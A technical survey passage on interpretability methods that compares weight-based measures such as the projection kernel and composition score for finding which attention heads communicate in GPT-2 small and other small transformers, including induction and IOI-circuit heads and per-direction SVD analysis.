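Yamagiwa and colleagues first tested the kernel on real heads in a two-layer model with eight attention heads per layer and no MLP blocks. Elhage and colleagues had used composition scores to link previous-token heads to induction heads in this kind of model. For each pair of heads, Yamagiwa and colleagues computed the kernel and the composition score, subtracted the average for random matrices and set negative values to zero. The kernel was large for only two pairs, which linked the two strongest previous-token heads to the strongest induction head. The composition score was large for only one of these pairs and relatively high for many other pairs.

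In GPT-2 small, the two measures give similar overall rankings of the 9,504 ordered pairs but differ on which pairs rank highest. Across all pairs, their rank correlation is between 0.84 and 0.89, depending on the route. Among pairs in the top 3 percent on either measure, it falls to −0.25 for queries, −0.11 for keys and 0.19 for values. Researchers usually examine only the highest-ranked pairs, so the choice of measure largely determines what they find.

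Many of the kernel's top pairs match known mechanisms. On the query route, the top 20 include links from inhibition head 8.10 to name-mover head 9.6 and to two of the backup heads that take over when the name movers are disabled. On the key route, previous-token heads 4.11 and 5.6 score highly with induction heads. The value route is harder to interpret because only one of its top 20 pairs joins two heads with known roles.

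The kernel is also much less sensitive than the composition score to how the weights are prepared. Folding in layer normalisation tilts the reading subspaces, so the angles change somewhat. But 57 of the kernel's top 60 connections (20 per route) were the same with raw and prepared weights, compared with 16 of 60 for the composition score.

### A benchmark of five measures

The benchmark that compared the two versions of the composition score also covered the kernel, linear CKA and Procrustes similarity. Researchers normally apply linear CKA to activations rather than weights. Procrustes similarity measures how well one matrix fits another after the best possible rotation. In GPT-2 small, 36 of the 144 heads had labels for known roles, and a measure did well if these heads appeared early in its ranking of all ordered pairs of heads.

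Their summary statistic is the area under the precision-recall curve, or PR-AUC. At each cutoff in the ranked list, precision is the fraction of heads found so far that have labels, and recall is the fraction of all labelled heads found so far. If the top pairs contain 15 different heads, of which 9 have labels, precision is 9/15, or 0.6, and recall is 9/36, or 0.25. The curve plots precision against recall for every cutoff, and the area under it is 1 if all the labelled heads come first. A random ranking scores about the fraction of heads that have labels, which is 0.25 in GPT-2 small, 0.11 in BLOOM-560M (44 of 384 heads), and 0.12 in Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct (41 of 336).

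| Measure | GPT-2 queries | GPT-2 keys | GPT-2 values | GPT-2 average | BLOOM average | Qwen2 average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projection kernel | 0.446 | 0.451 | 0.289 | 0.395 | 0.268 | 0.251 |
| Linear CKA on weights | 0.337 | 0.323 | 0.409 | 0.356 | 0.155 | 0.092 |
| Procrustes similarity | 0.328 | 0.269 | 0.428 | 0.342 | 0.147 | 0.091 |
| Composition score, single matrices | 0.245 | 0.359 | 0.305 | 0.303 | 0.224 | 0.222 |
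| Composition score, full products | 0.227 | 0.352 | 0.215 | 0.265 | 0.141 | 0.190 |
| Random ranking (approximate) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.12 |

The kernel has the best average in all three models. In GPT-2 small, the full-product composition score, which is the standard measure, is only slightly better than a random ranking on average and is worse than random on the query route.

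On value connections in GPT-2 small, Procrustes similarity and CKA clearly lead, and the kernel is close to chance. The kernel also trails CKA in BLOOM (0.164 against 0.193) and the full-product composition score in Qwen2 (0.137 against 0.156). Its advantage is therefore limited to query and key connections, which control where heads attend, and even there the single-matrix composition score is slightly ahead on keys in Qwen2.

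A second test measured whether heads of the same class have similar matrices. This is much harder because very few pairs count as correct: in GPT-2 small, for example, only 15 of the 10,296 pairs consist of two induction heads. The kernel again had the best average, 0.047, against 0.038 for Procrustes similarity and 0.013 for the full-product composition score. Much of the kernel's average came from the key matrices of induction heads, where it scored 0.685 and no other measure exceeded 0.137. The composition score did better than the kernel on previous-token heads, and Procrustes similarity did better on name movers.

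### What the benchmark rewards

The first test counts labelled heads rather than connections, so it scores a name mover paired with an unrelated induction head as two successes and a real connection between two unlabelled heads as a failure.

The benchmark results for CKA and Procrustes similarity show how serious this problem is. As Yamagiwa and colleagues define them for weights, neither measure can detect a shared subspace, because neither depends on which directions of the stream a head uses. Rotating one head's matrix in the 768-dimensional space would leave both scores unchanged, so two heads with perpendicular subspaces could receive a perfect similarity score. Yet the two measures ranked second and third on the benchmark for GPT-2 small, and they beat the kernel on values.

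Both measures probably succeed there because their top connections are concentrated in late layers, where labelled heads are more common. In the last two layers, 10 of the 24 heads have labels, compared with 26 of the 120 heads elsewhere, so a measure that simply favoured late heads would beat a random ranking. Of CKA's 60 top connections, 22 join two labelled heads, compared with 18 for the kernel and 3 for the full-product composition score; 60 random pairs would include about 4. The kernel's success on queries and keys is more convincing than its average, because many of its top pairs there match links that other experiments support.

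The labels are also partly the researchers' own. They took 24 from the original IOI study and added 12 heads, mostly previous-token and induction heads, that showed the attention pattern characteristic of their type on repeated random tokens. They also dropped two of the original induction heads, 5.8 and 5.9, because their scores on that test were too low. A head can pass such a test without contributing to the IOI task, and many heads have more than one function. Head 10.7, for instance, counteracts the name movers in the IOI circuit but also scores fairly highly as an induction head.

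The kernel also misses some known links. Yamagiwa and colleagues point out that the outputs of duplicate-token and induction heads overlap little with the keys of the inhibition heads, even though they are known to influence those heads. Low overlap with the keys is not in itself a failure, because path patching had located that influence mainly in the inhibition heads' values. But these links are also missing from the top 20 for values.

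One plausible reason is that the kernel is insensitive to narrow connections. If two heads communicate along a single direction, perfect alignment in that direction adds at most 1 to a baseline score of around 5 for random subspaces, and often higher for trained ones. Two other heads with faint overlap across many directions can easily rank above them. A low kernel therefore does not rule out communication, which is a more serious weakness than a few false alarms for anyone looking for unknown connections.

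A better benchmark would label pairs of heads rather than individual heads, using interventions to establish which pairs affect each other and through which route. Yamagiwa and colleagues suggest testing the measures on other tasks with known circuits, since the composition score may capture relationships that the IOI labels omit.

### A hub in layer 4

The kernel can also point to heads that nobody had singled out. In GPT-2 small, head 4.7 appeared in so many of the top connections that Yamagiwa and colleagues devised two scores to measure how central a head is. For the inlet score, they take each earlier head, find the later head that overlaps most with its output, and add the kernel value to that later head's score. For the outlet score, they take each later head, find the earlier head that overlaps most with its input, and add the kernel value to that earlier head's score.

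Head 4.7 had the highest inlet score on the value route, at 228, compared with 181 for head 11.3, even though only 48 heads come before layer 4 and 132 come before layer 11. Head 4.7 also had the highest outlet score on the key route. It therefore reads from directions that many earlier heads write to, and writes to directions that many later heads read from.

This pattern suggested that head 4.7 might simply pass information along, and its attention partly supports that. An identity head attends mainly to the current token, so it reads that token's vector and writes a transformed version back to the same position. On sequences of random tokens, head 4.7 gives the current token 36 percent of its attention on average, compared with about 3 percent if attention were spread evenly and 97 percent for head 0.3, the clearest identity head in the model. In BLOOM-560M, two identity heads, 5.2 and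 6.3, also rank highly on both scores.

It is less clear what such a head contributes. The residual stream already carries earlier outputs forward, so later heads could read them without a relay. Head 4.7 might amplify certain signals or move them into directions that later heads read more easily. Or it might rank highly only because it uses directions common to most heads. The overlap scores are compatible with all of these explanations, and Yamagiwa and colleagues leave the question open.

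### Following an induction head as it forms

The comparisons so far concern fully trained models, but principal angles can also be tracked during training to see when two components become aligned. Song, Xu and Zhong (2024) did this in *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition* for a two-layer model with one attention head per layer. The model had only one possible writer and one possible reader, so they didn't need to search for the right pair.

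The model learned to copy. Each 64-token training sequence contained a random segment of 10 to 19 tokens twice, surrounded by random filler. To test whether the model had learned the general rule, the researchers also used 25-token segments and made all tokens equally common, whereas in training some were much more common than others.

In a model with one head per layer, the head is usually as wide as the stream. Comparing the full subspaces would then be uninformative, because both would fill the whole space and every angle would be zero. They instead compared the 10 directions that the first head's OV matrix writes most strongly with the 10 that the second head's QK matrix reads most strongly. Their subspace matching score is the largest singular value of the product of the two bases, which is the cosine of the smallest principal angle. A direction's gain therefore affects whether it is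 included in the comparison, but not how much weight it gets.

Early in training, the matching score stayed near its level at random initialisation. The model learned which tokens were common and guessed those, which reduced its errors on familiar sequences but not on the new kind. Around step 2,000, the score jumped as errors on both kinds of sequence fell sharply. By the end of training, the first head was a previous-token head, even in completely random text, and the second was an induction head. A one-layer model only learned to guess common tokens.

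The alignment and the improvement coincide in time, which suggests that the alignment is part of how the model copies but does not prove that it caused the improvement. Like any measure based on the smallest angle, the score can also be high when only one direction out of ten is shared. Song and colleagues report similar results with an average over the directions, which makes it less likely that the jump reflects a single accidental match.

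Scores from models of different widths are not directly comparable, because two random 10-dimensional subspaces would score about 0.2 in a stream of 768 dimensions but roughly 0.7 in one of 64. Within a single model, the score at initialisation is a natural baseline, and the size and timing of the jump are more informative than the final score. Song and colleagues also found that the leading directions of previous-token and induction heads align closely in GPT-2 and larger pretrained models, where the two kinds of head are spread over many layers.

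## Measuring connection strength with composition scores

Principal angles give a direction the same weight whether a head amplifies it strongly or barely uses it. The composition score accounts for this difference. Elhage and colleagues introduced it in 2021 to work out which heads in a small model feed which others. It has since become the most widely used weight-based measure of connection strength, but researchers disagree about whether it can find real connections in larger models.

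### Computing the score

For a reader with matrix $R$ and a writer with matrix $W$, the score is

$$C = \frac{\|RW\|_F}{\|R\|_F\,\|W\|_F}$$

The numerator is large if the reader responds strongly to what the writer adds to the stream. Dividing by the two norms removes overall scale, so doubling every entry of $W$ leaves the score unchanged.

The score ranges from 0 to 1. It is 0 only if the reader's subspace is perpendicular to everything the writer writes. It is 1 only if each component uses a single direction and the two directions coincide.

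For two heads, $W$ is always the writer's OV matrix, while $R$ is $W_{QK,r}^\top$ for the query route, $W_{QK,r}$ for the key route and $W_{OV,r}$ for the value route. Each ordered pair of heads therefore has three scores, and can score highly on one route but near zero on another.

### An average of squared cosines

The formula does not make clear what a score of, say, 0.1 means. Splitting both matrices into the pieces of their singular value decompositions helps:

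$$R = \sum_k \sigma_k\,u_k v_k^\top, \qquad W = \sum_\ell s_\ell\,a_\ell b_\ell^\top$$

The reader takes input along each direction $v_k$ with gain $\sigma_k$, and the writer writes along each direction $a_\ell$ with gain $s_\ell$. Multiplying the two sums gives

$$RW = \sum_{k,\ell} \sigma_k\,s_\ell\cos\theta_{k\ell}\;u_k b_\ell^\top$$

where $\theta_{k\ell}$ is the angle between $v_k$ and $a_\ell$. The vectors $u_k$ are perpendicular to each other and have length 1, and so do the vectors $b_\ell$. The squared Frobenius norm of $RW$ is therefore the sum of the squared coefficients, $\sigma_k^2 s_\ell^2\cos^2\theta_{k\ell}$. The squared norms of $R$ and $W$ are the sums of their squared gains, so dividing by them gives

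$$C^2 = \sum_{k,\ell} p_k\,q_\ell\cos^2\theta_{k\ell}, \qquad p_k = \frac{\sigma_k^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}, \qquad q_\ell = \frac{s_\ell^2}{\sum_j s_j^2}$$

Wang calls this the weighted-cosine identity. Here $p_k$ is the share of the reader's squared gain in direction $k$, and $q_\ell$ is the writer's share in direction $\ell$. Each set of shares adds to 1, so the squared score is a weighted average of squared cosines. The score is high only if the directions the writer uses most are close to those the reader amplifies most.

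The two planes from the discussion of principal angles show how much the weights matter. The writer writes along $e_1$ and $e_2$, and the reader reads along $e_1$ and $0.5\,e_2 + 0.866\,e_3$. The principal angles are 0 and 60 degrees. Suppose the writer's gains are 3 along $e_1$ and 1 along $e_2$, so that its shares are 0.9 and 0.1. Each writing direction is perpendicular to one of the two reading directions, which leaves only two terms:

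$$C^2 = p_1 q_1 \times 1 + p_2 q_2 \times 0.25$$

| Writer's shares | Reader's shares | $C^2$ | Composition score | Projection kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.1125 | 0.34 | 1.25 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.3125 | 0.56 | 1.25 |
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.8125 | 0.90 | 1.25 |

In the first row, the writer puts most of its output along the shared direction, but the reader hardly amplifies that direction. In the last row, both components use it heavily. The projection kernel is the same in all three cases because the planes do not change.

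The score also depends on where the strong directions lie within each plane. If the shares stay as they are in the last row but the writer's two directions turn by 45 degrees within its plane, so that each lies halfway between $e_1$ and $e_2$, the kernel is still 1.25 but the score falls from 0.90 to 0.68. For two heads in GPT-2 small, the sum includes 4,096 angles, one for each pair of a reading and a writing direction, but there are only 64 principal angles.

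### When all gains are equal

If both components have $m$ equal gains, every share is $1/m$ and the identity becomes

$$C^2 = \frac{\text{PK}}{m^2}$$

The middle row of the table is an example, since $1.25/4 = 0.3125$. Yamagiwa and colleagues express the same relation by noting that replacing each weight matrix in the composition score with a projection matrix, whose nonzero gains all equal 1, gives the projection kernel. The two measures therefore differ only in that the composition score takes gain into account.

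This difference matters most for narrow connections, which the kernel tends to miss. Suppose two heads share one direction exactly and are otherwise perpendicular. If the shared direction accounts for a tenth of each head's squared gain, the composition score is $\sqrt{0.1 \times 0.1} = 0.1$, almost three times its chance level. If it accounts for only 1/64, the score is 0.016, which is below chance. The composition score can thus detect a narrow connection that both heads amplify strongly, but it is no better than the kernel at detecting one they amplify weakly.

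The chance level follows from the identity. If one component's directions are rotated at random, the squared cosine between any reading direction and any writing direction averages $1/d$ in a $d$-dimensional stream, so a weighted average of these terms also averages $1/d$, whatever the weights are. For GPT-2 small, the expected squared score is 1/768, which corresponds to a score of 0.036. In the three-dimensional example, the chance level corresponds to a score of 0.58, so the pair with equal gains scores slightly below chance even though its planes share a direction.

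Only the average score is independent of the gains. If a component's gain is concentrated in a few directions, its score depends on a few angles and can be far from average by chance. If the gain is spread over many directions, these chance effects mostly average out. The same score can therefore be unusual for one pair and ordinary for another, so Wang standardises each pair's score before judging it.

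### Connections to and from neurons

With a single write vector $w$ and a single read vector $r$, a pair of neurons has only one term in the sum, with a weight of 1. The score is the absolute cosine of the angle between the first neuron's write vector and the second neuron's read vector:

$$C = \frac{|r^\top w|}{\|r\|\,\|w\|} = |\cos\theta|$$

When a head writes to a neuron, the squared score is the average of $\cos^2\theta$ between the neuron's read vector and the head's writing directions, weighted by the head's gain shares. When a neuron writes to a head, the average is between the neuron's write vector and the head's reading directions, weighted the same way. Wang also applies the formula to the model's input and output matrices, treating the token embedding and position matrices as writers and the matrix that converts the final stream vector into next-token scores as a reader.

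Wang found that 140,927 of the 623 million ordered pairs of neurons in GPT-2 small have an absolute cosine above 0.2, or about one in 4,400. Random directions would produce about 14. He calls a pair above 0.5 a wire and found 2,066 wires, where none would be expected by chance. The highest value was 0.89. GPT-2 small therefore has rare but strong direct links between neurons.

For neurons, the sign of the cosine is worth keeping. A cosine of 0.5 means that a positive output from the first neuron raises the second neuron's input, and −0.5 means that it lowers that input, but both give the same composition score. For heads, too, a high score shows that the reader responds to the writer's output but not whether the response is useful. In an induction circuit, for example, the writer's output has to raise the attention score when tokens match, but a connection of the same size that lowered it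 would get the same composition score.

Wang tested the link from neurons to heads by ranking the neurons of GPT-2 small by their combined squared scores with five induction heads. Of the 200 neurons that scored highest with each head, between 76 and 142 were in layer 4, the layer of previous-token head 4.11. An even spread over the earlier layers would put at most 40 there. Part of this concentration may be due only to proximity, because two of the five heads are in layer 5 and neighbouring layers tend to use similar directions.

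Wang got better evidence from an intervention. Replacing the outputs of the 1,000 top-ranked neurons with their averages removed 19.5 percent of the model's benefit from seeing a random sequence a second time, while doing the same to random neurons from the same layers removed 0.1 percent. Replacing only the top 100 had almost no effect, so the top-ranked neurons are relevant as a group, but the ranking can't be used to pick out a small set of essential ones.

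### Other definitions of composition

We might expect a measure of composition to be 0 if the reader discards everything the writer can write, to be 1 if the reader discards nothing, and to change smoothly in between.

The simplest candidate is the share of the writer's dimensions that the reader does not discard. This satisfies the first two requirements but is useless for real weights. A head in GPT-2 small reads 64 dimensions of the stream and discards the other 704. A 64-dimensional writing subspace almost never contains a direction that lies entirely within those 704, so nearly every pair of heads gets a perfect score, even if the reader discards most of the writer's output. The determinant of $RW$, which measures how much a matrix expands or shrinks volume, is instead zero for every pair, because the product of two head matrices is 768 by 768 but has at most 64 nonzero gains.

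The Frobenius norm of $RW$ avoids both problems, because it changes smoothly and takes all directions into account. What remains is to choose the denominator, and there are at least three reasonable options. Write $G = R^\top R$ and $H = WW^\top$. The squared numerator is then $\text{tr}(GH)$, and the composition score divides it by $\text{tr}(G)\,\text{tr}(H)$. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a standard upper bound on such products, suggests dividing by $\|G\|_F\|H\|_F$ instead. Centered kernel alignment uses a denominator of this form. A third option is the largest value that the numerator could reach if we kept all the gains and only rotated the directions. That value is

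$$\sum_i \sigma_i^2\,s_i^2$$

with both sets of gains sorted from largest to smallest. A pair reaches this maximum if the reader's strongest direction coincides with the writer's strongest, the second with the second, and so on.

The three denominators give very different results. The values below are squared scores in a 768-dimensional stream.

| Pair | Traces | Cauchy–Schwarz | Largest possible value |
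|---|---|---|---|
| Two identity matrices | 0.0013 | 1 | 1 |
| Two heads with identical subspaces and equal gains | 0.016 | 1 | 1 |
| Two neurons with the same direction | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| An identity reader and any single neuron as writer | 0.0013 | 0.036 | 1 |
| Two random heads with equal gains (average) | 0.0013 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Two random neurons (average) | 0.0013 | 0.0013 | 0.0013 |

Wang defends the traces with the first case, where the reader and writer are both identity matrices. They match perfectly because an identity matrix passes every direction on unchanged. Their squared score is $1/d$ with traces, which is the chance level, while the Cauchy–Schwarz denominator gives them the maximum. Wang prefers the chance-level score because the pair communicates equally along every direction, so no selective alignment distinguishes it from other pairs. Traces also give all kinds of components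 the same chance level, while with the other two denominators the chance level depends on the gains.

This choice suits a search for specialised connections, but it makes the score a poor measure of how much information can pass from writer to reader. An identity reader discards nothing, yet its squared score is $1/d$ with every writer. A reader can therefore receive all of a writer's output even when the score is near chance.

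The choice also limits how high a score can go. Two heads with 64 equal gains cannot score above 0.125, even if their subspaces are identical, so a score of 0.1 is close to the maximum for them but weak for two neurons. Dividing by the largest possible value would correct for this, but then a reader like the one in the fourth row would get a perfect score with every writer.

### Sensitivity to scale and coordinates

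Yamagiwa and colleagues object that the composition score mixes the alignment of two components with the way each distributes its gain. The identity confirms this, because a few strong directions can dominate the score while the rest barely affect it. Whether this is a flaw depends on whether a direction's gain indicates how much the model uses it. It may not, because the vectors that reach a head may have little content along the directions it amplifies most.

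The same paper reports that scores on the value route tend to be lower where the denominator is larger, and that the norms of the QK and OV matrices vary from layer to layer. A larger norm cannot by itself lower the score, since multiplying all of a matrix's entries by a constant leaves the score unchanged. More likely, matrices with large norms also spread their gain differently or use different directions, perhaps because they come from different depths of the model.

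Their third objection is that the composition score depends on the choice of coordinates. For any invertible matrix $A$, the product $RW$ equals $(RA)(A^{-1}W)$, so replacing the reader's matrix $R$ with $RA$ and the writer's matrix $W$ with $A^{-1}W$ leaves the connection unchanged. The score generally changes, though, because the two norms in its denominator change.

This objection has limited force for an actual transformer. The replacement stretches the residual stream, and normalisation depends on the length of the stream vector, so the stretched model would generally behave differently. Rotations compatible with the normalisation step preserve both the model's behaviour and the score. The same objection applies to the projection kernel, since stretching the stream changes the angles between subspaces.

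A more practical concern is that the score depends on how the weights are prepared. Folding in layer normalisation changes both the gains and the directions of the reading matrices, and a coordinate with an unusually large learned factor can dominate a reader's largest gain share. This helps explain why so few of the score's top connections stayed the same after Yamagiwa and colleagues folded in the normalisation.

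### Early results and a bug

The composition score gained its reputation from a two-layer model without MLP blocks. Elhage and colleagues found one strong pattern in that model, where several second-layer induction heads appeared to use their keys to read from a single previous-token head in the first layer. A bug in their software made this pattern look clearer than it was.

The software reordered the factors of each matrix product to save computation. Cyclic reordering leaves a trace unchanged but can change a Frobenius norm. For example, $AB$ can be zero when $BA$ is not. The quantity the software accidentally calculated also depended on whether the later head's queries matched the information that the earlier head copied. An induction circuit requires this match, so its links scored high and most others scored low.

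The link to the previous-token head remained after the bug was fixed, but other connections also appeared. The corrected scores were less clear-cut than they looked in the published diagram, even in the model where the score had worked best.

### Whether whole-head scores find known links

When researchers call the composition score noisy, they mean that pairs of components known to communicate do not stand out from other pairs. The score contains no random noise in the usual sense, because the same prepared weights always give the same number.

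Merullo and colleagues reached this conclusion for GPT-2 small after trying to use whole-head scores to predict links already known from the IOI circuit. These included the value link from duplicate-token head 3.0 to inhibition head 7.9 and the query link from 7.9 to name-mover head 9.9. They describe the results as "largely noisy and uninterpretable", because the known pairs did not reliably score higher than pairs with random heads.

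They also cite Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, as evidence that the score is extremely noisy in larger models. That is weak support for a claim about larger models, because Singh and colleagues trained and analyzed a model with only two layers.

Wang found the opposite for a different part of GPT-2 small. For each of five induction heads (5.1, 5.5, 6.9, 7.2 and 7.10), he ranked all earlier heads by their key scores. Previous-token head 4.11 came first every time, among 60 to 84 candidates. He chose the induction heads by their behaviour but ranked the earlier heads using only weights.

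Both findings can be correct because they concern different kinds of connection. The squared score for a whole head is the average of the squared scores for its individual writing directions, weighted by gain share. Suppose a head has 64 equal gains, and one direction has a squared score 20 times the chance level while the others are at chance. The average is 1.3 times chance, so the whole-head score is only 14 percent higher than if every direction were at chance. If all 64 directions instead have squared scores of twice chance, the average is also twice chance, and the whole-head score is higher than in the first case even though no single direction stands out.

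The known links seem to differ in this way. Merullo and colleagues split heads into individual directions and found that one or two directions carried the query and value links of the IOI circuit, while no direction stood out in the key link from head 4.11 to induction head 5.5. Together with Wang's ranking, this suggests that the induction link is spread over many directions, the kind of link a whole-head score can detect. The inhibition heads' links are narrow and do not always use the strongest directions. Head 7.9, for example, communicates with the name mover mainly along its seventh-strongest direction, which counts for less than the six stronger ones when directions are weighted by gain.

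The benchmark by Yamagiwa and colleagues adds modest support, since the standard composition score clearly beat a random ranking in GPT-2 small only for connections through keys.

The papers also ranked different things. Wang compared writers for one reader at a time, so the reader's gains were the same in every comparison. Yamagiwa and colleagues ranked all pairs on a route together. A pair with concentrated gains can score higher than a pair with spread-out gains, so a joint ranking partly reflects concentration. A true link can rank first among a reader's inputs and still fall outside the top 20 for the whole model.

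Some of the disagreement between Wang and Yamagiwa et al. may come from differences in how they prepared the weights. These differences probably explain less of the disagreement with Merullo et al., who used TransformerLens, which folds and centres the weights by default when it loads a model.

Wang's result also calls for caution. Head 4.11 may rank first for induction heads because it ranks high for almost everything. Yamagiwa and colleagues found that its output has a large projection kernel with the keys of many later heads. Showing a link specific to induction heads would require checking that 4.11 ranks lower for other heads in layers 5 to 7. The five results also aren't independent, since the induction heads do similar work and may read similar directions.

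Some of the apparent noise may come from assuming that heads communicate in isolated pairs. Singh and colleagues trained a model to label an image by finding an earlier image of the same class in the sequence and copying its label. The model developed three previous-token heads, and all eight heads in its second layer behaved to some extent like induction heads. Each previous-token head could by itself support above-chance accuracy in at least one of the strongest induction heads, so many heads fed into many others. Removing any induction head except the strongest had almost no effect on accuracy, and removing the strongest reduced it by only about 1 percentage point. In a model wired this way, an accurate measure would give many pairs moderately high scores, and no single pair would have to stand out.

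Researchers could test these explanations with three links in GPT-2 small: 4.11 to 5.5 through keys, 3.0 to 7.9 through values, and 7.9 to 9.9 through queries. For each link, they would rank the earlier head against all other earlier heads for the same reader, once with raw weights and once with prepared ones. If preparation is the main cause of the disagreement, all three ranks should improve with prepared weights. If the breadth of the connection matters more, the key link should rank high either way, and the other two should remain hard to find until the heads are split into individual directions.

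## Splitting attention heads into single directions

A head in GPT-2 small can write along 64 directions, and its squared composition score averages over all of them. If it communicates with a later head along only one direction, the other 63 can hide the connection. In 2024, Merullo and colleagues therefore scored each direction separately. They worked mainly with GPT-2 small, where earlier research had identified pairs of heads that communicate, and repeated part of the analysis on Pythia-160M.

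### How the method works

The method treats each piece $s_\ell\,a_\ell b_\ell^\top$ of the writer's singular value decomposition as a possible channel. Mathematicians call such a piece a rank-one matrix because everything it writes lies on a single line, along $a_\ell$. The method has four steps:

1. Decompose the writer's OV matrix. This doesn't require working with the full 768-by-768 matrix. If $W_O = Q_O T_O$ and $W_V = Q_V T_V$ are QR decompositions, it is enough to decompose the 64-by-64 matrix $T_O T_V^\top$ and multiply its singular vectors by $Q_O$ and $Q_V$.
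2. Score each piece against the reader's matrix $R$:

$$C_\ell = \frac{\|R\,s_\ell a_\ell b_\ell^\top\|_F}{\|R\|_F\,s_\ell} = \frac{\|R\,a_\ell\|}{\|R\|_F}$$

3. Compare each score with the mean and standard deviation of all 64, and look for an outlier.
4. If a piece stands out, split the reader's matrix in the same way to find which of its directions picks up the signal. As with two neurons, the score is then the absolute cosine between the write and read directions.

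The writer's gain cancels in step 2, so a direction that the head barely amplifies can score as highly as its strongest one. The other 63 pieces also no longer affect a piece's score. In the earlier example of a head with equal gains and one direction at 20 times the chance level, that direction's piece scores 0.161 by itself, while the whole head scores 0.041.

### Channels between known heads

Merullo and colleagues first scored the pieces of the four inhibition heads in the IOI circuit against the queries of name-mover head 9.9. In each inhibition head, one piece scored much higher than the others. The clearest case was piece 8.6.2, which scored five standard deviations above the average for head 8.6. Pieces are numbered from 0 in descending order of gain, so 8.6.2 has the third-highest gain in its head.

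The researchers tested whether these pieces matter by setting one gain at a time to zero and running the edited model on IOI sentences. Their inhibition score is head 9.9's attention to "Mary" minus its attention to the first "John". Removing the top-scoring piece of an inhibition head usually lowered this score by 7 to 14 percent; the exception was head 7.3, where it had little effect.

That drop is modest, but the other three inhibition heads were still intact. In a stronger test, the researchers kept only the top-scoring piece of each inhibition head. The inhibition score fell from about 0.7 to 0.3, so four pieces out of 256 preserved almost half of it. When they instead kept each head's highest-gain piece, the score was only 0.04, so the directions these heads amplify most carry almost none of the inhibition signal.

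In another experiment, a head's whole output was replaced with a vector along one piece's write direction, and the vector's length and sign were varied. For piece 8.10.1, moving the vector one way made head 9.9 avoid the first name, and moving it the other way made the head avoid the second, regardless of which name was correct. Control heads and unrelated pieces did not have this effect. The direction therefore seems to encode a position in the sentence rather than a particular name. This evidence is not conclusive by itself, because such interventions can produce effects through pathways that the unedited model does not use.

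*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* supports the same reading with a different method, which traces the signals behind each attention decision on individual prompts. When the correct name came second, head 8.6 sent head 9.9 a signal that an automatic system labelled "second item in a parallel pair". The combined signals reaching head 9.9's queries under the two name orders pointed in markedly different directions, with a negative cosine between them.

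The value link from duplicate-token head 3.0 to inhibition head 7.9 uses two pieces, 3.0.1 and 3.0.2. On long sequences of random tokens, their directions separated repeated tokens from new ones quite well. Adding vectors from the plane spanned by these directions, at the position of one of the names and just before the inhibition heads, also changed which name the model avoided.

The key link from previous-token head 4.11 to induction head 5.5 had no such outlier, probably because it uses several directions together. Searching for a single outlier would miss a channel like this. Song and colleagues found that previous-token and induction heads in pretrained models share a low-dimensional subspace. Swapping QK matrices among the induction heads, or OV matrices among the previous-token heads, did not much reduce the probability of correct predictions. But removing the shared subspace from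 the attention calculation drastically changed accuracy, and keeping only that subspace had the opposite effect.

In Pythia-160M, Merullo and colleagues used path patching to find an inhibition head, 6.6, that affects mover head 9.5. Piece 6.6.2 dominated the inhibition signal. Adding the fully trained piece to the same head at earlier stages of training strengthened inhibition, and subtracting it weakened inhibition. One-dimensional channels therefore also occur outside GPT-2 small, although both models are very small and the Pythia evidence comes from only one head.

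### A space for positions in a list

If inhibition heads signal positions, they might also help a model keep track of longer lists. Merullo and colleagues tested this with prompts in which one sentence lists objects to buy and the next repeats all but one of them in a different order. The model has to supply the missing object. They made 250 prompts for each list length from 3 to 20.

With more than two objects, changing a single inhibition piece mostly moved head 9.9's attention to the first or last object. The researchers therefore varied three pieces together, one from each of heads 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. They left out head 7.3 because it had the weakest effect. Each piece took values from −100 to 100 in steps of 10, which gives 9,261 combinations. For each combination, they recorded which object head 9.9 attended to most.

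The resulting three-dimensional space had one region for each position in the list. The first and last objects had their own regions, and each additional object took up a wedge between them. At around nine or ten objects, the wedges became small and began to break up.

The researchers then set the three pieces to values from the region that corresponds to the correct object's position. This raised accuracy on lists of three objects from 64 to 86 percent. On lists of eight, accuracy rose to about 51 percent, roughly what the unmodified model achieves on lists of four.

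This shows that the space can control which object the model retrieves, but not that the edited model is better at working out which object is missing, because the researchers supplied the correct position. Crowding also cannot explain all of the model's errors, because the unmodified model is wrong on more than a third of lists of three, where the regions are still large and distinct. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model also uses the space poorly, and note its strong bias towards the last object. Larger models, up to 6.9 billion parameters, also lose accuracy as lists grow, though more slowly. The researchers did not test whether those models use the same mechanism.

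### Chance outliers and pairs chosen in advance

Picking the highest of 64 scores makes it look more unusual than it is. If there were no real connection and the scores followed a bell curve, the highest would still be about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean on average. Piece 8.6.2's score is well above that. An outlier also increases the standard deviation it is measured against, so no score out of 64 can be more than about 7.9 standard deviations above their mean.

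Searching the whole model is more likely to turn up high scores by chance. The 9,504 ordered pairs of heads in GPT-2 small have 608,256 pieces per route, and the highest of that many draws from a bell curve would average about 4.8 standard deviations above the mean. Concentrated gains make extreme chance scores more common, so a fairer test would randomly rotate the reader's directions many times while keeping its gains, then compare the observed maximum with the highest of the 64 scores from each rotation. This test would still not rule out directions that many heads share as the cause of a high score.

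Merullo and colleagues had less of this problem because they began with pairs already known to communicate. This also means their main results don't show how well the method finds unknown connections. They recovered much of the IOI circuit from weights alone, but only by starting from the known inhibition piece 7.9.6 and judging by eye which heads stood out.

In a broader search across all pieces in earlier layers, the piece with the highest score for head 9.9's queries had no clearly established role. This piece, 8.3.0, belongs to a head outside the IOI circuit, and removing it lowered the inhibition score by less than 0.01. Merullo and colleagues suspected that head 8.3 identifies words that fit the current context. When a sentence ended with a verb, the head gave about 35 percent of its attention to an earlier noun that suited the verb, but only about 5 percent to one that did not. However,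 adding a large multiple of the piece's write direction to the stream raised head 9.9's attention to the word that head 8.3 had picked out only from 9 to 12 percent, and the effect was inconsistent.

A static score also cannot reflect context. Franco and Crovella found that which singular directions matter for a head's attention depends on the input. Usually no more than 20 of the 64 directions were needed for a given pair of tokens, and often only two or three.

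### Whether singular vectors match meaningful directions

The method assumes that singular value decomposition splits a head into the same directions the model uses. This may not hold, because singular vectors must be perpendicular to each other, while the directions that represent different concepts need not be.

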